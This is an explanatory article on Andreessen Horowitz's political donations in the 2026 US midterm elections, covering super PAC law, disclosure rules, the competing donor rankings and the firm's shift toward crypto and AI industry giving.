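# Andreessen Horowitz's political giving in the 2026 US midterm elections

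## Who is Andreessen Horowitz, and how can an investment firm give unlimited money to elections?

Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is an American venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in 2009. It has become one of the largest investors in technology start-ups and is one of the largest known donors in US politics. In May 2026 The New York Times counted over $115.5 million in gifts from the firm and its founders to federal political groups ahead of the November midterm elections. No other known donor had given as much by then, though Elon Musk later passed them by a wide margin. Much of the money from the firm and its founders went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network of political committees, and to Leading the Future, a network that campaigns for light, national regulation of AI.

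### The firm and its business

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and buys shares in young companies that are not yet on the stock market. Many of those companies fail, so the profit comes from the few that grow large. The firm can turn that profit into cash only when the company lists its shares or a bigger company buys it. Firms typically charge their investors a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the money and keep about a fifth of the profits.

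The firm made its name with early investments in companies including Skype, Facebook and Twitter, according to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz's shiny new $15 billion* (2026). Later investments included Airbnb and Coinbase, a large US crypto exchange. The firm can make money when its holdings are sold. SpaceX bought one of them, the coding tool Cursor, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy another, OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The two deals were worth over $8 billion to a16z, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*.

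In January 2026 the firm announced that it had raised over $15 billion for new funds. All US venture firms together raised $66.1 billion in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). TechCrunch's *The venture firm that ate Silicon Valley just raised another $15 billion* reported that the new money brought the firm's total under management to over $90 billion. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*, written after the Times tally, put the total at over $100 billion. Most of this money comes from outside investors such as CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, which put in $400 million in 2023.

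Law matters to such a firm because a start-up's price depends on what buyers expect it to earn years from now. A statute or court case that closes off a line of business lowers that price at once, and a fund with many companies in the same field takes the loss on all of them. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, sued Coinbase in 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, and a defeat would have threatened much of the company's American business. The agency dropped the suit under President Trump. a16z's exposure goes well beyond Coinbase. Its crypto arm has raised nearly $10 billion across five funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund*. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), founders Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policies "the #1 threat" to start-ups.

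$115.5 million is far more than most congressional campaigns spend, but it is small relative to the firm's portfolio. If the firm keeps a fifth of its funds' profits, those funds would need roughly $580 million in extra gains for it to earn that back. That is a little under 6 percent of what the crypto funds have raised, or about 0.6 percent of everything the firm manages. This calculation doesn't show why the firm gave, and a donor cannot know beforehand that a gift will change any law.

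### The limits on gifts, and the two rulings of 2010

In the 2026 cycle, an individual could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal political committees report their donations and spending. The primary and the general election count separately, so an individual could give each candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle, as Covington's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explained. A donor would need more than 1,400 candidates to give away $10 million at that rate, and the two main parties together nominate fewer than 1,000 for Congress in a midterm year.

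Corporations may not give to candidates from their own funds at all. A company may, however, set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts from people such as executives and shareholders and passes them on to candidates within limits.

A super PAC, by contrast, may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which openly support or oppose a candidate without any candidate's involvement.

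This arrangement came from two court rulings, issued about two months apart, rather than from Congress. Both drew on a distinction made in *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The justices had accepted limits on contributions, because a large gift to a candidate might buy a favour in return, but rejected limits on overall spending, where they thought that danger was smaller.

*Citizens United v. FEC* applied this reasoning to corporations. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from funding such messages close to an election. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by 5 votes to 4. According to the FEC's summary of the case (2010), the ruling's central premise was that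 independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." The ruling left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place.

That freed companies to spend their own money. It did not yet let a group pool huge gifts, because an individual could still give a political committee only $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org, an association that planned to make only independent expenditures, challenged the cap, and on 26 March 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for it unanimously. The judges reasoned in three steps:

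1. The government may cap political gifts only to prevent corruption or the appearance of it.
2. The Supreme Court had just held that independent spending does not corrupt.
3. Gifts to a group that does nothing except spend independently therefore cannot corrupt either, so the government has no ground for capping them.

It became legal to give such a group $10 million, 2,000 times the old yearly limit. The argument depends on the second step, and most later criticism of super PACs targets that step.

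Both courts removed limits but upheld disclosure. Eight of the nine justices joined the disclosure part of the *Citizens United* ruling, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*. The appeals court thought the public had an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate, according to the FEC (2010). In *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, though, Brunet (2026) found that the top 40 midterm donors have given more money with less transparency since *Citizens United*, and that crypto has surged among them while labour has disappeared.

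The Supreme Court loosened the rules again on 30 June 2026, allowing parties to spend without limit in coordination with their candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reported. The decision did not raise the caps on what individuals may give to parties or candidates, so the super PAC remained the obvious route for a donor of a16z's size.

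### What "independent" forbids and allows

Whether spending is independent depends on the spender's dealings with the campaign. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out three conditions that an advertisement must meet to count as coordinated. Someone other than the campaign must have paid for it. Its content must bear on an election, for example by urging a vote for a named candidate. And the payer and the campaign must have had a certain kind of contact. This third condition is met if the candidate asked for the advertisement, was materially involved in decisions about its content, audience or timing, or discussed the campaign's plans and needs with the payer in a way that shaped it. Inside information passed through a shared contractor or a recent former employee can also meet it. Legally, a coordinated advertisement is a contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make.

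The exceptions are wide. A super PAC may use anything a campaign has put on a public website. A consulting firm may work for both a super PAC and a campaign if a written "firewall" separates the two teams. A candidate may also answer a super PAC's questions about policy, as long as the answers do not discuss campaign plans. An industry network can therefore ask every candidate about a crypto or AI bill and use the replies to choose whom to support.

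The test does not cover the relationship between the donor and the super PAC, so a donor may help found the group, finance it and guide its strategy. The test also does not stop the donor from lobbying the winner after the election.

In practice, campaigns and super PACs are less separate than the word "independent" suggests. The Campaign Legal Center (2023), a group that favours tighter rules, described "redboxing", in which a campaign posts its wishes on its website for friendly super PACs to read. Bailey (2026) recounted how the man who would soon manage Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign picked the leaders of the super PAC Never Back Down, which shared a law firm with the campaign.

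### One gift, from the donor to the television screen

In a hypothetical example, a donor gives $10 million to a national super PAC on 10 August 2026. On 8 September the super PAC passes the whole sum to an affiliate that supports candidates of one party. (Fairshake and Leading the Future both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.) On 1 October the affiliate airs an advertisement for a House candidate.

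A super PAC can choose to report monthly or quarterly in an election year, and that choice partly determines how soon the public learns of the gift. The dates below follow the FEC's 2026 calendars.

| Step | What the public can see | If both groups report monthly | If both report quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August: gift to the super PAC | Donor's name, date and amount | 20 September | 15 October |
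| 8 September: transfer to the affiliate | The transfer, in both groups' reports | 20 October | 15 October |
| 1 October: advertisement airs | The affiliate's name, on screen | 1 October | 1 October |
| Spending on the advertisement | Spender, candidate, purpose and amount | By the end of 3 October | By the end of 3 October |

Spending on the advertisement itself becomes public fastest. Under the rules in the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a group that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last 20 days before the vote, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. The deadline runs from when the advertisement reaches the public, not when the group books the airtime. The Campaign Legal Center objected in *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) that an FEC decision has let groups such as super PACs avoid this prompt reporting for some advertisements.

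A viewer on 1 October would see only the affiliate's name, which may give no hint of crypto, AI or venture capital. To identify the donor, someone has to find the national super PAC in the affiliate's report, then open the super PAC's own report. If the groups report quarterly, the reports needed will not all be available until 15 October, nineteen days before the election and after many people have voted early. Even then, they may not show whose money paid for which advertisement, because once several donors' gifts are in one account, the reports list money received and money spent without matching them.

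Later gifts stay hidden for longer. The last report before the election covered activity up to 14 October, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. Gifts received from 15 October to 23 November first appeared in a report due on 3 December, a month after the vote. Candidates' own committees must disclose large late gifts within 48 hours, but super PACs do not have to. Some groups plan around this gap by delaying their visible moves until after 14 October, according to a Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026). A CNBC analysis in Cameron's *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026) found that 22 super PACs formed and spent about $637 million in the last ten weeks of the race.

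### What nonprofits can hide

The donor in the invented case is eventually named, but could have stayed anonymous by giving the $10 million to a nonprofit, which then gave it to the super PAC. The super PAC must name the nonprofit as its contributor, but the nonprofit generally does not have to name its own donors. "Dark money" usually means money like this, whose amount is public but whose original source is not.

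This happened near the end of the 2026 campaign, when a nonprofit formed only weeks before supplied at least $26 million to a cluster of Democratic super PACs, according to a Times story excerpted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group filed a federal complaint. Republicans used the method too. Political Wire's *Super PACs Still Awash in ‘Dark Money’* (2026) quoted the Washington Sun on record gifts from dark-money groups to the super PACs close to both parties' leaders in Congress.

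*$1.4 billion in dark money* (Legum, 2026) uses FEC data to add up the election money from nonprofits that do not disclose their donors. The $1.4 billion combines their gifts to super PACs with their own election spending, up to the last reports before the vote, and is more than six times the figure for the same stage of the 2018 midterms. The true total is higher because the count leaves out all digital advertisements and mail that criticise a politician without asking for a vote. It also leaves out television and radio spots of that kind that ran more than 60 days before the general election.

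For this reason, every ranking of donors, including the one from May 2026 with a16z at the top, covers only *known* donors. Someone who gave more through nonprofits would not appear in it. The totals for people and firms that do appear would also leave out any money they gave through nonprofits.

### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 voters chose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Republicans held both chambers at the time. The election mattered to a16z because it would decide who wrote the next bills on crypto markets and on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

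Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By 22 November they had secured at least 258 House seats, their largest majority since the 1992 election, the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Two Louisiana districts still had runoffs scheduled for 12 December. Trump remains president, so bills from the new Congress will need his signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

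## How was the $115.5 million counted, and did the firm remain the largest donor?

The New York Times reported on 13 May 2026 that the firm and its founders had given $115.5 million. According to Latin Times, the investor George Soros came next with $102.9 million, followed by Elon Musk with $85 million and the trading billionaire Jeff Yass with $81.8 million. The firm's $12.6 million lead over Soros depended on counting the firm and its founders as a single donor, and probably also on including gifts made in late 2024. The firm stopped being the largest donor some time between July and September 2026, when Musk gave more than twice as much as the firm and its founders had given in eighteen months.

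### Where the money went

| Recipient | What it is | Amount | Share of $115.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | AI industry super PAC network | $50 million | 43.3% |
| Fairshake | Crypto industry super PAC network | $47.5 million | 41.1% |
| MAGA Inc. | President Trump's super PAC | $12 million | 10.4% |
| Republican National Committee | The party's national organisation | Nearly $0.9 million | 0.8% |
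| Other recipients | | About $5.1 million | 4.4% |

Engadget took the amounts for Fairshake, MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee from the Times. The Leading the Future figure is the sum of two rounds of gifts that Bloomberg found in federal filings. These four recipients received about $110.4 million. The two industry networks, Fairshake and Leading the Future, received 84 percent of the total.

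The party gift came from Andreessen. The limits on gifts to parties are much higher than the $3,500 limit on gifts to a candidate. In 2025 and 2026, a person could give a national party committee $44,300 a year for general use, plus $132,900 a year for each of three special accounts, which pay for conventions, buildings and legal costs. That makes $443,000 a year, or $886,000 over the two years, so Andreessen's gift of nearly $0.9 million was about the most that one person could legally give to the committee.

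Part of the other $5.1 million can be traced with data from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026) published the OpenSecrets list of the largest individual donors to super PACs and other outside groups. The list shows $55.78 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz, or $111.56 million together. OpenSecrets classed 12.4 percent of this as money for right-leaning groups and 0.1 percent as money for left-leaning ones.

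About $13.8 million went to right-leaning groups, with $12 million going to MAGA Inc. and $1.8 million to others. Left-leaning groups received about $0.1 million. The remaining 87.5 percent, or $97.6 million, nearly matches the $97.5 million that Fairshake and Leading the Future received together.

Roughly $1.9 million of the missing money seems to have gone to smaller partisan groups. The last $3 million or so probably went to recipients that OpenSecrets leaves off this list, such as candidates, party committees and ordinary PACs. These estimates are inferred from the totals of two counts made more than five months apart, so a gift made over the summer could make them slightly wrong.

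### Who gave the AI money

Some accounts list the $50 million given to Leading the Future as a gift from the firm, and others list it as $25 million from each founder. Mistaking these for separate gifts would double the total to $100 million.

The two $50 million figures almost certainly count the same money. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that each founder had given $12.5 million, together about half of the $50.8 million the network had raised. In April, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported another $25 million from the two men. That brings their total to $50 million, or $25 million each if they also split the second round equally. A second $50 million would bring the amount received by the four named recipients to about $160 million, far above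 the Times total of $115.5 million.

FEC rules make this confusion easy because they count a partnership's gift as coming from both the partnership and its partners. The partners divide the gift according to their shares of the profits or an agreement among themselves. The same rule covers a limited liability company (LLC), a common legal form for investment firms, unless it has chosen to be taxed as a corporation or its shares trade publicly. If an LLC's only owner is an individual and it has not chosen corporate taxation, its gift counts as that person's.

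A committee that receives a gift from a partnership reports the full sum under the partnership's name, then lists each partner's name and portion on "memo" lines. These lines are informational and do not count toward the committee's receipts, so anyone who downloads the data and adds up every line will count the gift twice.

OpenSecrets appears to split a16z's gifts equally between the founders. Engadget described the $47.5 million for Fairshake as the firm's money, but the OpenSecrets totals for the two men are identical and too large to exclude it. Subtracting $25 million for Leading the Future and half of the MAGA Inc. money from each founder's total leaves almost $25 million, which is close to half of the Fairshake money ($23.75 million).

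### Counting a firm and two people as one donor

The Times grouped donors who act together, and the news agency AFP adopted this method for its own October count, published in Hürriyet Daily News as *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*. According to AFP, a business and its leaders count as a single donor, as do business partners and married couples where relevant. For example, Coinbase and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, are one donor, and so are Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, the married owners of the packaging supplier Uline.

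Without the grouping, the firm would not have led in May. If the two founders had split the $115.5 million evenly, each would have given about $58 million and ranked below Soros, Musk and Yass.

There is still a good case for grouping Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the same firm and gave equal amounts to the same outside groups. Counting them separately would make one coordinated effort look like two medium-sized ones. Soros's figure is also a family total. Fortune (2026) cited a Washington Post analysis that put giving by George Soros and his son Alex at about $102.8 million, mostly through the family's Democracy PAC. The Post and Times totals differed by about $0.1 million, which suggests that newspapers can agree closely on a donor's total when they count the same people as the donor.

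Combining related donors for some entries but not others distorts a ranking. Musk had given about $445 million by mid-October, three weeks before the election. Cameron noted that FEC records listed slightly over $110 million under Musk's own name. Musk gave much of the rest through entities such as the Elon Musk Revocable Trust and a nonprofit called United States of America Inc. An analyst who combined a16z's giving with its founders' but searched only for gifts under Musk's name would still have ranked the firm above him.

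It is therefore imprecise to call the firm the largest donor, even for May. The top entry on that list combined the company and its two founders, and news reports attributed most of the money for Leading the Future to the founders individually.

### Including gifts from late 2024

Federal data normally covers two-year periods that begin on 1 January of an odd year. But AFP, following the Times, counted everything given since 6 November 2024, the day after the last presidential election. a16z gave over $23 million to the crypto industry's main super PACs on 6 November, according to Coinlive, a crypto news site.

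Starting the count before January 2025 makes sense because the gift came after voting had ended. The money could no longer help anyone win in 2024, but Fairshake could save it for the midterms. A count that began in January 2025 would assign the gift to the 2024 election.

Leaving out the $23 million could change who ranks first, though. Without it, the firm and its founders would have had at most $92.5 million in May, which is more than the published totals for Musk and Yass but about $10 million less than Soros's. A proper recount would also remove whatever Soros and the others gave in the last eight weeks of 2024. Soros would still have led unless he gave more than about $10 million of his total in those weeks.

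The start date also affects how much the firm's giving seems to have grown. Coinlive put the firm's 2024-cycle total at about $63 million, so $115.5 million is an increase of 83 percent. It is unclear whether the $63 million already includes the $23 million gift of 6 November. If it does, the gift is counted in both cycles. Counting it only in 2026 would cut the 2024 total to about $40 million, which means the firm's giving nearly tripled, while counting it only in 2024 would make the increase about 47 percent.

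Other organisations used different rules and found a different top donor. Americans for Tax Fairness, which campaigns for higher taxes on the wealthy, ranked billionaire families, so a company could not appear. Common Dreams reported a version of that ranking with Musk first at roughly $71 million and Yass second at $55 million.

### Money that the tally leaves out

The May tally left out anonymous gifts, which no ranking of known donors can include, and some public ones. It covered only the firm and its two founders, so it excluded gifts from a16z's other partners and employees and from companies in which a16z had invested, such as Coinbase. Coinbase and Armstrong gave close to $57 million by AFP's count, most of it to Fairshake. This money doesn't belong in a16z's total, because Coinbase is a separate company with its own leaders, but the crypto industry's campaign was much larger than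 any one donor's share of it. Ripple Labs and its co-founder Chris Larsen gave over $68 million, again mainly to Fairshake. Together, Coinbase and Ripple and their leaders gave about $125 million, more than a16z and its founders.

Federal rankings also leave out spending on state politics. The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers* reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spent over $106 million in California, partly to fight a proposed wealth tax. That is within $10 million of the a16z total, yet Brin is not near the top of the federal rankings. Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs for races in states including California, Texas and Illinois.

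Nonprofits that hide their donors create a different problem, because they can appear in a ranking as donors themselves. Four of the 15 largest contributors in AFP's October count were such groups, and together they gave about $400 million. One Nation gave almost $138 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and Majority Forward gave $104 million to the main super PAC for Senate Democrats. House Majority Forward gave $95 million to help House Democrats, and the American Action Network gave over $64 million to help House Republicans.

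The politicians helped by that money may know well who supplied it. In an Al Jazeera debate quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *Tracking the money* (2026), the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that such money is dark only to voters. If so, a party's leaders may rank donors differently from a public list.

### How Musk and others overtook the firm

Musk announced in May 2025 that he would spend "a lot less" on politics. AFP found that he had given over $365 million by 21 October 2026, including $278 million after 1 July. This implies that he had given roughly $87 million by the end of June, about $28 million less than a16z and its founders.

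Elon Musk passed a16z and its founders in the third quarter. Political Wire's *Three Megadonors Are Powering the GOP Spending Edge* (2026) quoted Politico's finding that he gave at least $276 million to support Republicans between July and September. He gave $158 million of that in one gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, which was more than a16z and its founders had given in total. AFP dated the gift to September, but Musk's other gifts in the quarter totaled about $118 million, so he could have taken the lead earlier in the summer.

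The Times reported Musk's new gifts on 12 October, a few days before the filing deadline. A spokesman for his super PAC confirmed the numbers, according to the Associated Press story *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (ABC News, 2026). So for up to three months, public records showed a16z as the largest donor even though Musk had already given more.

Richard Uihlein overtook the firm in the same filings. A $66 million gift to a single super PAC took his total for the cycle past $130 million. Before that gift, he had given roughly half as much as a16z and its founders. Yass came close to the firm's total, as his own rose from $81.8 million in May to $109 million in October.

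Between May and October, the firm and its founders gave almost nothing more to federal groups. AFP reported in October that they had given $50 million to Leading the Future, $46.8 million to Fairshake and $12 million to MAGA Inc., almost the same amounts as in May. AFP's overall total was over $113 million, slightly below the Times figure from five months earlier. Past gifts still count toward the total, so the two counts must have included different things. Most of the money had arrived by mid-April, early enough for the two industry networks to use it in primaries, while Musk's largest gifts came just before the general election.

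### Musk's final total

Four different figures for Musk's giving circulated within about six weeks, and most of the differences have simple explanations.

- **Over $365 million** was AFP's count on 21 October. Committees had to file their last pre-election reports the next day, so this count probably missed most gifts made after September.
- **$445.6 million** covered gifts through 14 October, including those from the nonprofit that Musk controls, as reported in Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*.
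- **$474 million** was the Times figure on 2 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, it covered disclosed gifts to both federal and state groups since 1 January 2025, and about $16 million of it went to state efforts.
- **$486 million** was Bloomberg's figure after the post-election reports of early December. It included $41 million that Musk gave in the final days, as Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) reported.

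Adding $41 million to $445.6 million gives almost exactly the December figure, so Bloomberg seems to have extended the federal count. The Times total was higher than other counts at the same stage because it also included state money and apparently some federal gifts the others left out. Musk's full total must be higher than $486 million because he also made dark-money gifts this cycle.

Musk gave $486 million, which is 4.2 times the a16z total from May and nearly $200 million more than he gave in 2024. No donor had given as much in one cycle before, except candidates who funded their own campaigns.

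He also concentrated his spending far more, with about $224 million going to Texas alone, according to Stanciuc. That was nearly twice what a16z and its founders had given nationwide. Almost all of the Texas money was meant to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, who lost to the Democrat James Talarico.

### Why the rankings disagree

By late October several organisations had published rankings from the same federal records. They placed the firm and its founders differently.

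| Donor | Times, May | AFP, 21 October | OpenSecrets, 31 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z, Andreessen and Horowitz | $115.5 million | Over $113 million | $55.8 million for each founder |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | Over $365 million | $445.5 million |
| Richard Uihlein | Below $81.8 million | Over $135 million, with Elizabeth Uihlein | $142 million |
| One Nation | Below $81.8 million | Almost $138 million | Left out, as a nonprofit |
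| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $109 million | $109 million |
| George Soros | $102.9 million | At least $102 million | Outside the top ten |

Most of the difference comes from what each list counted as a single donor. OpenSecrets listed individuals, so Andreessen and Horowitz tied for sixth place. Their combined $111.56 million would have put them third, just ahead of Yass. AFP combined them but also ranked nonprofits, and the founders came fourth behind Musk, One Nation and the Uihleins. Al Jazeera's list of the 50 largest contributors, which Dominican Republic Post republished, also included both people and organisations.

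The rankings also differ in which gifts they include. OpenSecrets counted only money for super PACs and other outside groups, so Andreessen's gift to the Republican National Committee did not affect his place. This choice may matter far more for Soros, who was not in the OpenSecrets top ten even though his $102 million would have placed him fourth. That is probably because much of the family's money goes through Democracy PAC, and a list of gifts by individuals can miss money that a donor's own committee passes on.

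Timing also makes the totals harder to compare. AFP put the giving of Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, at $52.6 million on 21 October, and MarketWatch put it at $82.9 million ten days later. Cameron then reported $57.9 million on 4 November, although Cameron and MarketWatch both credited OpenSecrets. One of them may have used older data or a different table. It is also unclear when the count begins. Cameron described the OpenSecrets figures as covering 2025 and 2026, but the total for the two founders is hard to explain unless it includes the crypto gift of November 2024.

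The organisations also sort the money by party in different ways. Al Jazeera assigned each contributor to a single category. By its count, Republican-aligned contributors supplied $1.67 billion of the top 50's $2.77 billion, and Democratic-aligned contributors supplied $832 million. The other $264 million came from bipartisan or special-interest contributors, including backers of crypto and sports betting. OpenSecrets tracked where each donor's gifts went, so it could report that 12.4 percent of the founders' money had gone to right-leaning groups.

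### The firm's place among the largest donors

The two founders' combined giving almost certainly ranked below Musk's and Uihlein's in the final count. On the OpenSecrets figures, they would have needed over $30 million in new gifts after mid-October to catch Uihlein, and over $330 million to catch Musk. Third place was less secure, because Yass was only about $2.6 million behind them and could have passed them in the last weeks of the campaign.

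In early October, before Musk's summer gifts became public, the 20 largest donors had given $1.2 billion of the roughly $9.8 billion raised for the election, according to a CNBC analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026). The $115.5 million from a16z and its founders was about 1.2 percent of that total. Money for outside groups was much more concentrated, with 100 individuals accounting for 64 percent of it, according to OpenSecrets findings reported by Cameron.

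The firm differs from the other large donors in the kind of group it chose. Fourteen of CNBC's 20 largest donors gave only or almost only to the Republican side, and Brunet found that the biggest midterm donors as a group lean further towards Republicans than they did before *Citizens United*. Andreessen and Horowitz sent 87.5 percent of their money to groups that OpenSecrets assigned to neither side, while every other donor in the OpenSecrets top ten sent at least 94 percent to groups on one side.

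That label describes the groups that received the money, and a network unaffiliated with either party can still help one more than the other. Nearly all of the founders' openly partisan money went to Republicans, most of it in the $12 million given to MAGA Inc.

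## How did the firm come to give on this scale?

Andreessen and Horowitz gave to politicians long before their firm did, but in much smaller sums. The firm itself began giving in December 2023. By May 2026 the firm and its founders had sent about $156 million to two industry networks and President Trump's super PAC.

| When | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to spring 2024 | Fairshake and its arms | About $22 million |
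| 30 May 2024 | Fairshake | $25 million |
| 6 November 2024 | Fairshake and its arms | Over $23 million |
| 2025 | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 2025 and March 2026 | MAGA Inc. | $12 million |
| 2025 to May 2026 | Fairshake | About $24 million |
| Reported in April 2026 | Leading the Future | $25 million |

### Earlier gifts to both parties

LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, lists $250,000 from Andreessen to a "non-federal" account of the Democratic National Committee. That gift must be more than twenty years old, because a 2002 law stopped the national parties from taking money for such accounts. Andreessen also gave $200,000 to Restore Our Future, the super PAC that backed Republican Mitt Romney for president in 2012.

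Horowitz moved in mostly Democratic circles. Arc Magazine described barbecues at his California home where technology executives mixed with musicians and politicians, and Kamala Harris came to one. In July 2024 both founders described themselves as long-time Democrats, according to Chapman and Allison's *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (2024). That is only partly accurate for Andreessen, because he had given to Romney.

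By the second half of 2023 the founders were choosing which lawmakers to support based on their views on crypto. Together with Chris Dixon, who runs the firm's crypto arm, they gave the legal maximum to several Democrats who favoured the industry. *What Marc Andreessen's 'spirit walk' means for crypto* (Roberts, 2024) quotes a profile in the news outlet Puck that named Representatives Ritchie Torres and Jake Auchincloss and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand as recipients. In January 2024 the firm hosted a fundraiser for Tom Emmer, a leading House Republican. It had also hired consultants from both parties.

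### "Politics and the Future"

The firm announced its new policy in Horowitz's blog post *Politics and the Future*, published on 14 December 2023. Horowitz wrote that the firm would get involved in politics "for the first time" by supporting candidates who shared its view of technology. He called its members "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone who supported an optimistic future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". The post covered AI, crypto and biology but named no bill or candidate, so the firm was free to decide which candidates qualified.

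Critics doubted that the issue was technology in general. Within about a week, Tech Policy Press described the post as part of a political project to leave venture profits almost untaxed and venture-backed companies almost unregulated. Roberts thought Andreessen might want to persuade lawmakers to support crypto, or might simply need favourable rules to cash out the firm's crypto investments. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, since both would lead the firm to support the same candidates.

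A week after Horowitz's post, the firm announced its first gift to Fairshake. In *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, a16z crypto said crypto's supporters had to show they "can be a force, too" to counter the lobbies of the big banks and technology companies. The firm added that it would not control how Fairshake spent the money.

### Crypto money in 2024

On 30 May 2024 Dixon announced another $25 million for Fairshake, which brought the firm's total to $47 million. The crypto company Ripple had announced a gift of the same size the day before. Schwartz (2024), in *Venture giant a16z ramps up political push with additional $25 million donation*, noted that the industry was already gaining support in Washington. The Senate had voted 60 to 38 to overturn a guidance document on crypto from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Trump had begun to court crypto voters. The firm was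 therefore giving more to a campaign that seemed to be working.

Chapman and Allison found slightly less, $44 million, in FEC records under the firm's legal name, AH Capital Management. The other $3 million or so probably went to Fairshake's two partisan arms, which the firm included in its own total. The FEC attributed half of the $44 million to each founder, but the money was the firm's. In August 2024, a16z crypto said that neither founder had given to Fairshake personally.

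The firm and its founders gave about $63 million in the 2024 cycle, according to Coinlive. That total must exclude the $23 million the firm gave Fairshake on 6 November, because that gift and the earlier $47 million add up to $70 million. The 83 percent rise to $115.5 million therefore doesn't count the November gift twice, and about $16 million of the 2024-cycle money went to recipients other than Fairshake.

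### The turn to Trump

On 5 July 2024 the founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, published an essay on "Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They promised to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues." Eleven days later they endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. Andreessen had already spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June.

They gave three main reasons, which Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, set out in detail.

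- **Tax.** The Biden administration had proposed a 25 percent tax on unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of things the owner has not sold, for people worth over $100 million. A start-up's founder can pass that mark on paper after a funding round while holding little cash. If the founder's shares rose in value by $200 million, a 25 percent tax would come to $50 million, and the founder might have to sell part of the company to pay it. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw".
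- **AI.** The founders objected to President Biden's executive order on AI, which they thought would leave the technology to a few large companies. Andreessen also claimed that White House officials had talked of classifying whole areas of mathematics. This is his own account of a private conversation.
- **Crypto.** They accused the SEC of trying to crush the industry by suing companies one at a time instead of writing clear rules. They also objected to Biden's veto of a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto.

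As Hetzner pointed out, the founders did not mention that the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022 had given regulators a reason to look harder at the industry, or that venture firms had played a part in the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank.

Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, put more weight on the founders' complaint in the podcast that they had not met Biden or Gary Gensler, then head of the SEC. They had met senior White House staff and the commerce secretary, and had asked to see Gensler at least six times. Masnick concluded that they wanted access and power more than any particular policy. The complaint fits that view, but a firm with billions of dollars in crypto also had good business reasons to want a meeting with the regulator who was suing crypto companies.

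All three reasons the founders gave for the endorsement concerned the firm's business, so in a sense it followed the single-issue rule. It was harder to reconcile with a promise to ignore party, because the president appoints the heads of every agency and influences every other issue too. The founders planned to support Trump with their own money, not the firm's, according to Chapman and Allison. LittleSis lists $4.5 million from Andreessen to Right for America, a super PAC that backed Trump in 2024.

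### A commitment beyond one election

On 4 November 2024, the day before the 2024 election, the firm pledged over $23 million to Fairshake for the 2026 midterms, as BNN Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported. Few candidates for 2026 had announced by then. In a16z crypto's *A long-term view of crypto policy*, Dixon promised to support helpful policymakers from either party "regardless of what happens in the 2024 elections". The firm's pledge, a new one from Coinbase and Fairshake's remaining money gave Fairshake $78 million for the midterms, according to CoinDesk's *Andreessen Horowitz Donates $23M to Crypto Super Pac Fairshake for 2026 Elections* (2024).

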